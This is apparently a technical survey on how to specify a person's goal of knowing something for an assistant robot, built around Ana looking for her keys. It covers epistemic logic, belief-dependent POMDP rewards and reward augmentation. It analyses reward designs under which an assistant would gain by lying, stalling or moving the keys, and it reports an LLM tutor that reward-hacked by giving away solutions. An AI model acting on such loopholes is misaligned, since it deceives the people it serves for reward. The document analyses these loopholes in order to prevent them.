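In the formula ∃x K in(x), x must stand for a place, not just any phrase that picks out the right place. Stone describes an agent that plans to look up Bill in the phone book and call him. The phrase "Bill's phone number" denotes the correct number, but the agent cannot dial it without knowing the digits. Similarly, Ana already knew that her keys were "where she left them", so a robot would not help her by telling her this, even though it is true.

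Jan Plaza introduced an operator for knowing a value in 1989, and logicians usually write it Kv. If *loc* is the location of the keys, then Kv loc is true when loc has the same value in every state that Ana considers possible. At the start it has four values across her four states. After she hears and believes "in the drawer", it has only one. For four places, Kv loc says nothing that the formula with four K's doesn't already say, but if Ana wanted to know the four-digit code of a safe, the equivalent formula would have 10,000 parts. Kv also makes it easy to describe one agent's knowledge about another's. Suppose Ana searches for the keys herself and the robot hears her call from the next room, "There they are!" It now knows that she knows where they are, without knowing this itself:

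K_robot Kv_Ana loc, but not Kv_robot loc

Yanjing Wang and Jie Fan (2013) added a conditional form, Kv(φ, loc), which is true if loc has the same value in all of Ana's possible states where φ holds. After she finds the desk and the coat empty, Kv(¬in(shelf), loc) is true. If someone then tells her that the keys aren't on the shelf, she knows where they are.

### How sure and how exact

K has no degrees, so even a very unlikely state counts as much against knowledge as a likely one. Under the working definition of knowledge, a modeller can instead require Ana's probability for the true place to reach some level, say 0.95. The level should be above 0.5, because otherwise she could be "sure" of two places at once. The belief also has to be true, because Ana can give a high probability to the wrong place. After finding the desk and the coat empty, she gives the shelf a probability of 0.67, so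 at a level of 0.6 she would count as sure of the shelf, which is wrong.

The level determines what the robot has to do. Suppose Ana thinks the robot names the right place nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the three wrong places at random. When she hears "in the drawer", her probability for the drawer rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1/3), which is 0.75. One sentence would bring her to 0.95 only if she thought the robot was right about 98.3 per cent of the time. If she trusts it less than that, it will have to show her the photograph as well. With a physical goal, the modeller could derive the level from the consequences of looking in the wrong place. A purely epistemic goal has no such consequences within the task, so Ana has to say how sure she wants to be, or the modeller has to decide for her. The modeller can also do without a level and reward every improvement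 in her belief, using a formula that grades probabilities against the truth.

The modeller also has to specify how fine the answer should be. Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, represents a question as a *partition*, a set of possible answers of which exactly one is true, while noting that this is an idealisation. Ana's question has four answers. A coarser partition might contain only the rooms of the house, and a finer one might divide the drawer into front and back. Anyone who knows the finer answer also knows the coarser one, but the reverse doesn't hold. Ana's sister is coming to collect the keys, so "in the drawer" is exact enough if the drawer is nearly empty, but too vague if it is full. Fineness also affects confidence, because someone who is 95 per cent sure the keys are in the drawer may be far less sure that they are in its back left corner.

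An answer can also include the truth along with too much else. Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, gives the example of a program that has to list everyone who has sent its user a message headed "MAKE MONEY FAST", so that the user can block them. If the goal requires only that the list include these senders, a list of all the user's correspondents satisfies it. Golden therefore adds a strict form of the goal, which requires the list to contain these senders and nobody else. A robot that recited all four places to Ana would also be saying too much, since its answer would include the drawer but she would know no more than before.

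If there is more than one such object, the modeller also has to decide whether Ana wants one location or all of them. She has one set of keys, but she might own three pairs of glasses. To know where all of them are, she has to know that there isn't a fourth pair. The planner in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) keeps a record for this purpose, called *local closed world information*. After running the Unix command that lists all the files in a directory, the planner records that its list for that directory is complete. If a file isn't on the list, the planner concludes that the directory doesn't contain it. For a directory that it hasn't listed, the file's presence is unknown. Ana makes a similar assumption in her four-place question, that the keys are in one of the four places.

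### When, for how long and who else

Golden calls information goals "inherently temporal". Each involves both the time that the answer is about and the time by which the person wants it. Golden's notation assumes that people want to know as soon as possible what is true now, but other combinations are just as natural. Ana might want to know tonight where her keys were this morning, because she is trying to remember where she had been, or she might want to know now where they will be when her sister arrives. One answer serves for all these questions if nobody moves the keys, but if a visitor may move them, the questions are different goals, and the robot could achieve one and fail at another.

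The modeller also has to choose how long Ana must retain the knowledge. If she only has to know where the keys are at one moment, the robot can tell her, collect its reward and then tidy the keys away. Golden and colleagues' planner guards against a similar loss. If it needs the lengths of all the files in a directory, it protects this knowledge between the step that supplies it and the step that uses it. Compressing one of the files would make its length unknown, so the planner reschedules the compression or otherwise prevents it from undoing the knowledge. Moving a new file into the directory is also a threat, which the planner can handle by checking that file's length. Moving a file out is harmless, since the planner still has the lengths of the remaining files.

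A person can also lose knowledge by forgetting. The modeller can require that Ana know where her keys are at every moment of some period, or can average her knowledge over the period, an option Carr considers for the accuracy of an inquirer's beliefs. An average lets good moments make up for bad ones. If Ana knew where her keys were all afternoon but forgot just before the doorbell rang, she would do well on average but be unable to answer her sister. When one moment matters more than the others, the goal should specify that moment.

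Last, the modeller has to decide who must not learn the answer. If the goal mentions only Ana, the robot may shout "in the drawer" across a room full of guests. Adding the condition that the visitor must not know where the keys are, ¬Kv_visitor loc, gives only weak protection. If knowing requires a probability of at least 0.95, a visitor who gives the drawer a probability of 0.94 doesn't count as knowing, but would still try the drawer first. A stricter condition requires the visitor's probabilities to stay unchanged. The robot can then show Ana the photograph on her phone, but it should not stand next to the drawer while doing so.

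### The keys on the table

The robot can let Ana know where her keys are without telling her anything. It takes them out of the drawer and puts them on the table in front of her. She sees them there, so ∃x K in(x) is true with x = table. If the modeller allowed only the four original places, the robot could instead move the keys to the desk and open it in front of her.

Suppose the robot expects Ana to mishear one sentence in ten but never to overlook something on the table. Moving the keys is then more likely to succeed than speaking, so a planner that maximises the chance of success will move them, and Ana's sister will find the drawer empty.

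Golden's language for information goals offers one remedy. Each goal has a left side, which the planner evaluates in the initial state, and a right side, which it evaluates in the final state. In the example of the unwanted messages, the left side picks out the senders whose messages the user has already received, and the right side requires that their addresses be in the file. If the planner evaluated both sides in the final state, and erased messages no longer counted as received, it could meet the goal by erasing the messages and producing an empty file. Golden compares the two sides to the "initially" and "satisfy" goals of SADL, an earlier language he designed with Daniel Weld.

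Under this remedy, the goal is for Ana to know at the end where the keys were at the start. If the robot silently puts them on the table, she doesn't know whether they came from the desk, the coat, the shelf or the drawer, so the robot has failed. But the remedy is incomplete, because the robot could tell her that the keys are in the drawer and then move them to the shelf while she isn't looking. This would meet the goal, since she would still know where they were at the start, but she wouldn't know where they are now.

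A second remedy is to forbid the robot to change the answer. The planner then has to distinguish actions that change the world from actions that only reveal something about it. Golden and colleagues mark the effects of each action as causal or observational, a distinction they credit to a 1992 paper by Etzioni and others. They label conditions in a similar way. Before the planner lists a directory, it has to make sure that the directory is readable ("satisfy") and learn the directory's path name ("find-out"). A modeller can then use these labels to rule out every plan in which the robot has a causal effect on the location of the keys. The table compares the three versions of the goal.

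| What happens | Ana knows where the keys are at the end | Ana knows where they were at the start | Ana knows where they are at the end, and the robot hasn't moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot tells her and leaves the keys alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot silently puts them on the table | Yes | No | No |
| The robot tells her, then puts them on the table in front of her | Yes | Yes | No |
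| The robot tells her, then moves them to the shelf unseen | No | Yes | No |
| A visitor moves them to the shelf, and the robot tells her only that they are there now | Yes | No | Yes |

If the sister is coming, the last column is right in every row. In the bottom row, the visitor has changed the answer, and the robot has kept Ana up to date.

The prohibition only needs to cover changes to the location of the keys. Thielscher defines *pure sensing* as an action that leaves the state of the world exactly as it was, but a robot limited to such actions couldn't cross the room or open the drawer to check. The prohibition should also concern what the robot does, not what happens to the keys. If the goal were that the keys stay in the drawer, the robot would have a reason to lock it and keep the sister out. However, the robot shouldn't be allowed to ask the visitor to fetch the keys.

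Carr defines an *intervention* into a question as an act that changes the objective chances of some of its answers from what they would otherwise have been. Asking the visitor to fetch the keys raises the chance of the answer "on the table", so it is an intervention into the question of where the keys are. Opening the drawer is an intervention into the question of whether the drawer is open, but not into the question of where the keys are.

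### Discovering an answer and making one

Carr uses the definition to attack the theory that the best thing an inquirer can do is whatever leads to the most accurate beliefs in expectation. People can come to have true beliefs either by discovering how things are or by making things match their beliefs, and the theory treats both as equally good. In one of Carr's examples, someone wants to know where a flock of birds with complicated migration habits will be next January. The inquirer could watch the birds and follow other birdwatchers' reports, or build a sanctuary so lavish that the birds are sure to settle there. The sanctuary gives the more accurate belief, so the theory requires the inquirer to build it, but Carr thinks good inquiry clearly doesn't require this.

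A defender might reply that an inquirer who intervenes loses other knowledge. In Carr's example, a biologist who burned down a small, unpredictable ecosystem would know exactly what it will contain from then on, but would never learn how it would have developed. Carr answers by changing the example so that most of these facts would remain hidden even from a patient observer. The expected gain in accuracy from the fire then outweighs the loss, so the theory would still require the biologist to light it. Another reply is that lighting a fire is not an act of inquiry. Carr doubts that acts of inquiry form a separate class, because almost everything people do gives them evidence, even eating a taco, which shows that the salsa hasn't gone off.

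Carr's argument rests on a judgement about these cases, and someone who doesn't share it can insist that the biologist knows more after the fire. The modeller doesn't need to settle this for Ana's robot, because the sister's empty-handed trip to the drawer is reason enough to reject moving the keys. Carr's diagnosis still applies to the robot. If a goal requires only that a belief and the world match, an agent that can change the world may find it easier to do that than to inform anyone.

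As a possible replacement, Carr sets out *zetetic observationalism* ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry), without endorsing or rejecting it. On this view, accuracy about a statement has value for an inquiry only if none of the inquirer's available actions would change the chance that the statement is true. In Ana's task, the robot can carry the keys anywhere, so accuracy about where they will be in ten minutes has no value for the inquiry. But the robot can't change where the keys were when Ana asked, so accuracy about that does have value, just as it does under Golden's reading in the initial state. Accuracy also has value for the conditional statement that the keys will be in the drawer if the robot leaves them alone, which for most purposes is what Ana wants to hear.

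Carr acknowledges that, on this theory, learning the answer to one's own question often has no value for the inquiry, and only related facts do. The theory is also compatible with some interference. The biologist may introduce a new species to see how it interacts with the others, because how the ecosystem responds to newcomers doesn't depend on whether the biologist introduces one. For the same reason, the robot may lift a scarf out of the drawer to see what is under it, or pick up the keys, check that they are Ana's and put them back.

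### When the robot may move the keys

If Ana wants to have the keys, moving them is the task. If she wants to know where they are, moving them may also be right, depending on why their current location matters to her. Someone who complains that she never knows where her keys are wants them to be in a predictable place. Hanging them on a hook by the door every evening changes the answer to her question, as she wants. Carr's bird sanctuary would be excellent for someone who wanted to see the birds in January and didn't care where they would have gone by themselves.

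The robot may also have a reason to move the keys that has nothing to do with Ana's question. If they are in the coat and it is about to go to the cleaner's, the robot should take them out and tell Ana both where they were and where they are now, so that she can correct anyone who still thinks they are in the coat.

In Ana's case, the sister expects the keys in the drawer, and Ana has said she only wants to know where they are, so neither reason for moving them applies. If the robot thinks the table would be more convenient, it can suggest moving them there, and if Ana agrees, the specification changes.

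### A specification for Ana's task

| Choice | For Ana |
|---|---|
| What she wants | To know where the keys are, as she has told the robot |
| Possible answers | Desk, coat, shelf, drawer |
| Confidence | At least 0.95 for the true place |
| Time the answer is about | The present, at each moment until her sister arrives |
| Deadline | Before she has to open anything |
| Retention | Until her sister arrives |
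| Who must not learn it | Nobody, so the robot may say it aloud |
| What the robot must not do | Move the keys or get someone else to move them |

Let b_t(x) be Ana's probability at time t that the keys are in place x, and let loc_t be the place where they really are. If t₁ is the deadline and t₂ the moment her sister arrives, the goal is

b_t(loc_t) ≥ 0.95 for every t from t₁ to t₂,

together with the ban on moving the keys. At the start b_t(loc_t) is 0.1, and it becomes 1 if Ana hears the robot and fully believes it. If a visitor then moves the keys to the shelf without her noticing, it falls to 0, and the robot has to tell her again. Strictly read, the goal has already failed by then, so a modeller who expects visitors would allow the robot a minute or so to report the change.

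## Rewarding the assistant for what the person can then achieve

To serve Ana without writing her beliefs into the objective, a modeller can try rewarding the robot for how well she can do once it has finished. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) designed such a reward for worlds where everyone sees everything. Klassen and colleagues extended it to people who see only part of the world, but found the extended method hard to apply to someone who wants to learn where an object is.

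The robot acts first. When it reaches a terminal state, where its own task ends, it stops and the person starts. Along the way the robot collects its own reward r, such as −1 for every step. At the end it also receives a payment proportional to the person's expected return:

r′ = α₁ · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), if s_{t+1} is not terminal

r′ = α₁ · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s_{t+1})], if s_{t+1} is terminal

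Here h is what the person has observed while the robot was working, and V(h, s) is her expected return if she starts from state s with that history. The robot may not know what she wants or how she will go about it, so E averages over the value functions she might have. The discount γ is 1 in the examples below.

The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's own reward and the person's return count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call them caring coefficients and show their effect in a small grid world where two agents share the only key to a factory. Both agents act at once, and the first also earns α₂ times the second's reward. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, losing 8 points to save the second 8.

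A reward that comes only at the end can give the robot a reason to stall. If Ana's expected return is −4, the robot can avoid receiving that −4 by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy still finishes if every step carries a penalty for the robot, there is no discounting, and at least one policy is certain to reach an end from every state.

### Why the value depends on both history and state

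The 2021 version used a value function V(s) that depends only on the state, which works if the person can see the state. Suppose Ana wants the keys in her hand, and the robot stops in s₀, with the keys in the drawer and all four places shut. Her return is −1 if the robot has told her where the keys are and −4 if it has said nothing. Both cases end in s₀, so V(s₀) would need two values.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, describe the general problem that the state doesn't show whether an agent has already gathered the information it needs. Averaging over the histories that could have led to s₀ doesn't work, because they can have any length, and the probability of a history given a state isn't well defined without a fixed time.

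A value V(h) that depends only on the history is well defined, but it measures the return Ana expects, which may differ from the return she will get. If she has heard nothing, she will need one opening to find the keys in the desk, two in the coat, three on the shelf and four in the drawer. Weighting these by her probabilities gives V(h) = −(0.4 · 1 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.2 · 3 + 0.1 · 4) = −2. The robot can see that the keys are in the drawer, so it knows that her return will be −4. If it falsely told her that they were in the coat, and she believed it, V(h) would rise to −1, because she would expect to find them at the first opening. A robot rewarded according to V(h) could therefore increase its reward by lying.

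V(h, s) avoids both problems because it takes into account the history, which determines what Ana will do, and the state, which determines what she will find. Baisero and Amato tested this kind of value by training agents that have to gather information. In their "Heaven-Hell" tasks, an agent has to choose the right way at a fork and can first visit a priest to learn which way that is. When the value depended on the state alone, it was the same at the fork before and after the visit. The value based on both history and state was higher after the visit, and only the agent trained with it learned to solve these tasks.

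### Paying only for harm avoided

The payment rises with the person's return, so the robot can earn by improving her situation as well as by leaving it alone. A modeller may not want a cooking robot to rearrange the kitchen for people's benefit. Klassen and colleagues therefore offer a variant with a *reference state*, in which the robot receives the smaller of two amounts:

min(E[V(h, s_{t+1})], E[V(⟨⟩, s₀)])

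The second amount is the person's expected return from the initial state with an empty history (written ⟨⟩). The robot loses if it leaves her worse off than that, and gains nothing if it leaves her better off.

In Ana's case, this variant removes the robot's reason to help. Telling her where the keys are raises her return from −4 to −1, but the smaller of −1 and −4 is still −4, so the robot earns no more than by saying nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that it can also do some harm without losing reward, as long as it does enough good to make up for it. For example, it could move the keys somewhere Ana would never look and then tell her where they are.

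The two formulas also take the minimum at different points. The 2021 formula takes it separately for each possible value function, while the later formula averages over the value functions before taking the minimum. Only the later formula therefore lets a gain for one possible person offset a loss for another.

### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a human comes in. The robot sees everything, but the human can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. Each agent loses 1 point for every action it performs.

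The researchers compared the augmented reward with two baselines. In the first, the robot received only its own reward. In the second, it also received the payment, but calculated as if the human could see everything. The table shows how much each robot changed the human's return, where −∞ means the human could not complete the task.

| Experiment | What the human faces | Augmented reward | Own reward only | As if the human saw everything |
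|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wants the dishes and will check both cupboards if necessary | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | Wants the utensils and will check both cupboards if necessary | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Wants the dishes but will check only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D | Can't see that the floor is wet and relies on a warning sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E | May see food in an open cupboard, but not that it has expired | 0 | −8 | −8 |

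In A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and can leave them in either cupboard. It doesn't know which the human wants, so it gives each a probability of one half. If it considers only its own reward, it leaves everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. If it assumes that the human sees everything, it puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, which is easier to reach. This does no harm in A and C only because the human happens to want the dishes, which were already there. With the augmented reward, the robot puts both items back where the human expects them, although this lowers its own reward by 4. The researchers set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01, so one point for the human outweighed four for the robot.

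In D, a robot that takes the shortest route knocks over the "Wet Floor" sign, and the human then slips and loses 10 points. The robot with the augmented reward makes a detour and loses 2 points. In E, an open cupboard leads the human to correctly believe that there is food in it. The human loses 3 points going to eat the food and 5 more from getting sick. Only the robot with the augmented reward takes the extra step of closing the cupboard.

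These results show that a reward without explicit beliefs can make a robot avoid creating harmful ones, whether false, as in D, or true, as in E. They provide little evidence about real people, because the researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand and only the robot learned its policy. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith add in an appendix to *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* that all the environments were deterministic, so each number follows from the set-up. The human never sees the robot act and so always starts with an empty history. This means that none of the five experiments includes a robot that tells someone something, a gap that matters for Ana.

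### What Ana's robot earns

Suppose α₁ and α₂ are both 1. If Ana wants the keys in her hand, telling her where they are saves her three openings and gains the robot 3 points. It will tell her if doing so reduces its own reward by less than 3 points. Carrying the keys to her would gain it 4 points, so it will do that instead if the extra work reduces its own reward by less than 1 point. The robot values her knowledge as a means, according to the number of openings it saves her.

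If she only wants to know where they are, she has no reason to open anything, so her return is 0 whether or not the robot speaks. If speaking carries any penalty, the robot will keep quiet.

A modeller who writes Ana's policy by hand might try to avoid this by making her search until she knows. She would then open three places without help and none with it, so the robot would again gain 3 by telling her. But the robot would be rewarded for the openings she doesn't make. It could gain the same 3 by falsely saying "in the coat", because Ana would think she knew the answer and not search. It could also gain reward by locking all four places.

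False beliefs reduce the robot's reward only if they lower her return, and they may not lower it even when she wants the keys in her hand. If the robot falsely says "in the coat", she opens the coat first, then the desk, the shelf and the drawer, which is four openings, as many as if it had said nothing. The lie would lower her return only if she gave up after one empty place, like the human in experiment C. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no direct penalty for causing false beliefs, although one might consider such beliefs bad in themselves.

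### Adding a final question

The modeller can repair the method by extending Ana's task. After the robot finishes, someone asks her where the keys are, and she earns 10 if she names the right place. If she has to answer at once, she names the place she thinks most likely. The table shows her return when she must answer at once, when she may search first, and when nobody asks.

| What the robot does | She wants the keys in her hand | She only wants to know, no question | Question she must answer at once | Question she may search before answering |
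|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Tells her the truth | −1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Falsely says "in the coat" | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries the keys to her | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot says nothing and she has to answer at once, she names the desk and earns nothing. If the robot has told her the truth, she names the drawer and earns 10. The world state is the same in both cases, but her value function now depends on what she knows.

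The robot's reward for helping depends on when Ana is asked the question. If she may search first, she opens three places, works out that the keys are in the drawer and earns 10 − 3 = 7 without help. Telling her where they are then adds only 3 to the robot's reward, which again measures the openings she is saved. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 100 would not change this, because she would find the answer anyway. To make the robot's reward measure her knowledge, the modeller has to put the question before any search, which also matches the deadline in her specification.

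Lying lowers the robot's reward by 7 if she may search first, but by nothing if she has to answer at once, since she would have been wrong anyway. A penalty for wrong answers and the option to say "I don't know" would make her answer only when she was sure enough. This idea belongs with rewards for beliefs. The question also leaves the robot free to move the keys if "in my hand" counts as a right answer. One remedy is to count her sister's return too, since the sister will look in the drawer and find nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give a form of the reward with a separate weight for each person.

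The modeller has now specified by hand the question, when it is asked, which answers count as right and how much reward they earn. The modeller has also written the policy Ana uses to turn what she has heard into an answer. This policy has to specify whether she hears the robot over the running tap, trusts it and remembers what it said, so it contains the theory of her beliefs that the method was supposed to avoid. Even then, a right answer may be a lucky guess, which is one limit of using test questions to check whether she has learned anything.

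Researchers who train language models as tutors already use final questions of this kind. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewards a tutor partly for the share of correct answers that a simulated student gives after their conversation. The student is another language model, so nobody has to write its policy by hand. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that this student sees the same problem again with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor can earn its reward most easily by giving the solution away.

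Macina and colleagues wanted the student to learn a method, so they tested the student on a variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, leaving only the student's own notes. Giving the solution away no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, and a tutor trained on this test alone still gave the solution away in 61 per cent of conversations. The researchers had to add separate penalties for giving the solution away and for making false statements. Ana, by contrast, wants to be given the answer. If a modeller hid the robot's sentence from her before asking the question, she would go back to naming the desk, and the robot would get no reward for telling her. So even with a final question, the modeller has to decide what counts as learning.

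### A planner that keeps track of beliefs

Explicit beliefs in the model don't solve Ana's problem if the objective remains physical. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) also models a robot that acts first and a person with a limited view who acts second. In the main example, a human commander has to find a medkit on one floor of a building without knowing which room it is in. The robot puts it in a wagon, shows her what is inside and leaves the wagon in room E.

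Their planner keeps a set of the states that the commander considers possible and updates it with everything she observes. It looks for a plan for the robot that minimises

α · k + (1 − α) · C

where k is the number of steps the robot takes before she starts, and C is the change in her cost compared with working alone. The plan must lower her cost, she must be able to recognise the saving, and k must stay below a limit. The planner takes her goal, her way of planning and her perception as given, and it assumes that she is paying attention. As Klassen and colleagues note, it also requires actions with certain outcomes.

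In six test problems, the plans lowered the person's cost by 37.5 to 80 per cent. Kulkarni and colleagues also showed online participants the robot's behaviour with and without the step where it displays the wagon's contents. With that step, 25 of 31 participants thought the robot was helping, but only 6 did without it. People may therefore not notice help unless the robot makes it visible, and a model that assumes they know about the help would not account for this.

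The commander's knowledge is still only a means of reducing her cost. If the modeller gave this planner "the keys are in the drawer" as Ana's goal, her cost would be zero from the start, so the planner would find no way to help. In a second study, the robot carries away one of two medkits, and the commander never learns that it existed. Kulkarni and colleagues count this as hiding an unnecessary complication. That is reasonable if she only has to collect the medkits still on the floor, but not if she wants to know how many there were.

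### For and against leaving beliefs implicit

The main advantage of the implicit approach is that the modeller doesn't have to decide which beliefs are good for someone. The formula is the same whether the robot should keep a warning sign standing or close a cupboard containing expired food. It measures help by what people can do, and related work uses this measure without identifying a particular goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method for training a coding assistant to fill in predictable text, so that programmers can spend their time on design decisions. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the robot is rewarded for people's power to pursue many possible goals, and it forms no beliefs about which goals they actually have.

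A defender could use this breadth to answer the objection about Ana. Much of what people want to know is useful later. If Ana has a 0.2 probability of needing the keys herself this evening, telling her where they are is worth 0.2 · 3 = 0.6, even though she says she only wants to know. A model that covered enough of her future would give most of her knowledge some value.

This reply works for knowledge that Ana may use, but it still treats that knowledge as a means. Carrying the keys to her would be worth 0.2 · 4 = 0.8, so the robot would still have a reason to take them out of the drawer. If she is merely curious, telling her is again worth zero. Newer work on human power doesn't necessarily help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) assumes a fully observable world, in which Ana would already see her keys.

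Another objection concerns where the value functions come from. Klassen and colleagues (2022) suggest that the robot could simulate the human by sampling possible reward functions, learning a policy for each and estimating the resulting values. The robot needs to have the same actions available as the human and to know what the human would observe, so the modeller still has to supply an observation model. A simulated Ana who has learned the best policy might also remember everything she hears, which the real Ana might not.

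Finally, an assistant rewarded only for a person's return may do better by keeping information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that when an assistant shares the person's reward exactly, its best policy sometimes includes actions that show her less than an otherwise equivalent action would. Such actions may signal something else the assistant knows, help it learn her preferences, or make a decision easier for her if she makes more mistakes when she has all the information.

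Emmons and colleagues also show that this interference is less sinister than it sounds. If we judge the assistant's policy as a whole instead of its single actions, there is always a best pair of policies without interference. A person who knows the assistant's policy can also still form well-calibrated beliefs, though she will be less certain. But their reward, too, depends only on world states and actions. Suppose the robot hides a detail so that Ana opens the right place more often. This helps her get her keys, but it fails her if that detail was what she wanted to know, and the robot's reward is the same either way.

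## Rewarding beliefs directly

If Ana's knowledge should count for its own sake, the modeller can compute the reward from a belief, regardless of what she later does with the knowledge. Most of the mathematics for such rewards concerns agents rewarded for their own certainty, so it is easiest to begin with Ana searching alone, where she is the agent and the reward depends on her own belief.

### A reward on the agent's own belief

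Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, motivate their model with a task very similar to Ana's. An agent wants to know where a hidden object is and can work it out by visiting every location but one. They change the reward rather than put the whole history into the state, which would create far too many states. Their *ρ-POMDP* (rho-POMDP) has the same states, actions, observations and probabilities as an ordinary POMDP, but its reward ρ(b, a) depends on the agent's belief b and its action a.

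An ordinary POMDP also gives each belief a reward, by averaging the rewards of the states:

ρ(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) · r(s, a)

This average cannot reward certainty as such. Suppose Ana should earn 1 for being certain, whichever place she is certain of. Then r has to be 1 in all four states, so the average is also 1 when she has no idea where her keys are. In a ρ-POMDP, the reward doesn't have to be such an average.

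A common choice is based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(b) = −Σ_x b(x) · log₂ b(x)

Entropy is 0 bits if Ana is certain and 2 bits if she thinks all four places are equally likely. Her starting belief has an entropy of 1.85 bits. Because the reward should rise as uncertainty falls, Araya-López and colleagues use negative entropy plus a constant. For four places, this is 2 − H(b), where H(b) is the entropy of belief b. Ana would receive a reward of 0.15 with her starting belief and 2 once she was certain.

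The agent plans with a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a belief with n steps left in terms of values with n − 1 steps left:

V_n(b) = max_a [ρ(b, a) + γ · Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) · V_{n−1}(b^{a,o})], with V₀(b) = 0

Here b^{a,o} is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a and observation o. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the average value of the beliefs the agent may have next, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

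Suppose Ana looks one opening ahead. If she opens the desk, she finds the keys with probability 0.4 and has no uncertainty left. With probability 0.6 the desk is empty, and her belief over the other three places has an entropy of 1.46 bits. Her expected entropy after opening the desk is therefore 0.6 · 1.46 = 0.88 bits. It is 0.97 for the coat, 1.12 for the shelf and 1.38 for the drawer, so the desk is the best place to start. Unlike the reward that only penalised openings, this one gives her a reason to open something, provided that the reward for the drop in entropy exceeds the penalty for an opening.

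Her aim still differs from that of someone who wants to get the keys. Once she has found the desk and the coat empty, checking either remaining place would remove all her uncertainty, so both choices are equally good under an entropy reward. That other person should try the shelf first, because it is twice as likely to contain the keys.

Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-defined problem would always have an ordinary reward. They reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use. In surveillance or exploration, for instance, people may not know beforehand what they will find or how to react to it. The modeller does the same by ending Ana's task once she knows.

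### Low entropy or information gain

A modeller could also reward *information gain*, the reduction in entropy. If the modeller measures the gain from the starting entropy, rewarding it leads to the same plans as rewarding low entropy. Rotman and Indelman (2022) point out in *involve-MI* that the two rewards then differ only by the starting entropy, which is the same whatever the agent does.

*Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) measures information gain from a later point, after the action has changed the world but before the agent has looked. In its example, a robot that is unsure of its position can move fast or slowly. The fast move adds m bits of uncertainty and the slow one adds fewer, h bits. A sensor reading after either move removes k bits. The slow move leaves the robot less uncertain, so it results in higher negative entropy.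 Lauri and colleagues write that information gain is larger for the fast move, although by their own definition it is k bits for both. Either way, rewarding information gain gives the robot no reason to move carefully. Under such a reward, Ana could keep getting reward by asking a visitor to shuffle the keys among the four places and then looking for them again.

### Why convexity helps

Many planners for ordinary POMDPs rely on the shape of the value function. With finitely many steps left, it is the upper surface of a finite set of planes. Each plane belongs to one plan and is stored as a vector α, which lists the return of that plan in every state. The value of a belief is the highest of these planes at that point:

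V(b) = max_α Σ_s b(s) · α(s)

Such a surface is *piecewise linear* because it consists of flat pieces. It is also *convex* because the value of a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the same mixture of their values.

Convexity is a natural property for a reward on information. Before Ana opens the desk, her belief is a mixture of the two beliefs she might have afterwards, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. If ρ is convex and looking carries no penalty, her average reward after looking is at least as high as her reward before.

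Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, the value function is convex at every step. If ρ is also piecewise linear, existing algorithms need only a small change, which is to represent ρ as a list of vectors and combine these with the vectors for future returns. If ρ takes n vectors to represent, an exact planner generates n times as many vectors at each step as the unmodified algorithm would.

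Negative entropy is convex but curved, so no finite set of planes describes it exactly. A planner can approximate it from below by choosing a finite number of beliefs, drawing the tangent plane at each, and using the highest plane at each point. Standard error bounds fail here because the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the error in the reward is still at most C · δ^k, where δ measures how far a belief can be from the nearest tangent point, C is a constant, and k is greater than 0 and at most 1. With a discount γ below 1, the error in the value after exact updates is at most C · δ^k / (1 − γ). The modeller can therefore make the error as small as needed by adding tangents.

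### Rewards that are not convex

Some natural rewards are not convex. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) describes an agent that monitors a museum and has to locate a visitor with a given certainty. The agent earns 1 when its highest probability for any location exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This reward jumps at the threshold, so it is neither convex nor continuous. Rewards for limiting what an agent learns can also fail to be convex, for example if it should learn some facts about a patient but as little as possible about the other facts.

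For such rewards, Thomas and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. POMCP, a well-known version for POMDPs, starts each simulation from one possible state and follows it through a tree of actions and observations. For Ana, one run might assume that the keys are on the shelf and another that they are in the coat. If the reward depends on the state, the planner can average the rewards from these runs. But a single run contains no uncertainty about the keys, so it doesn't show how uncertain Ana would be after finding the desk empty.

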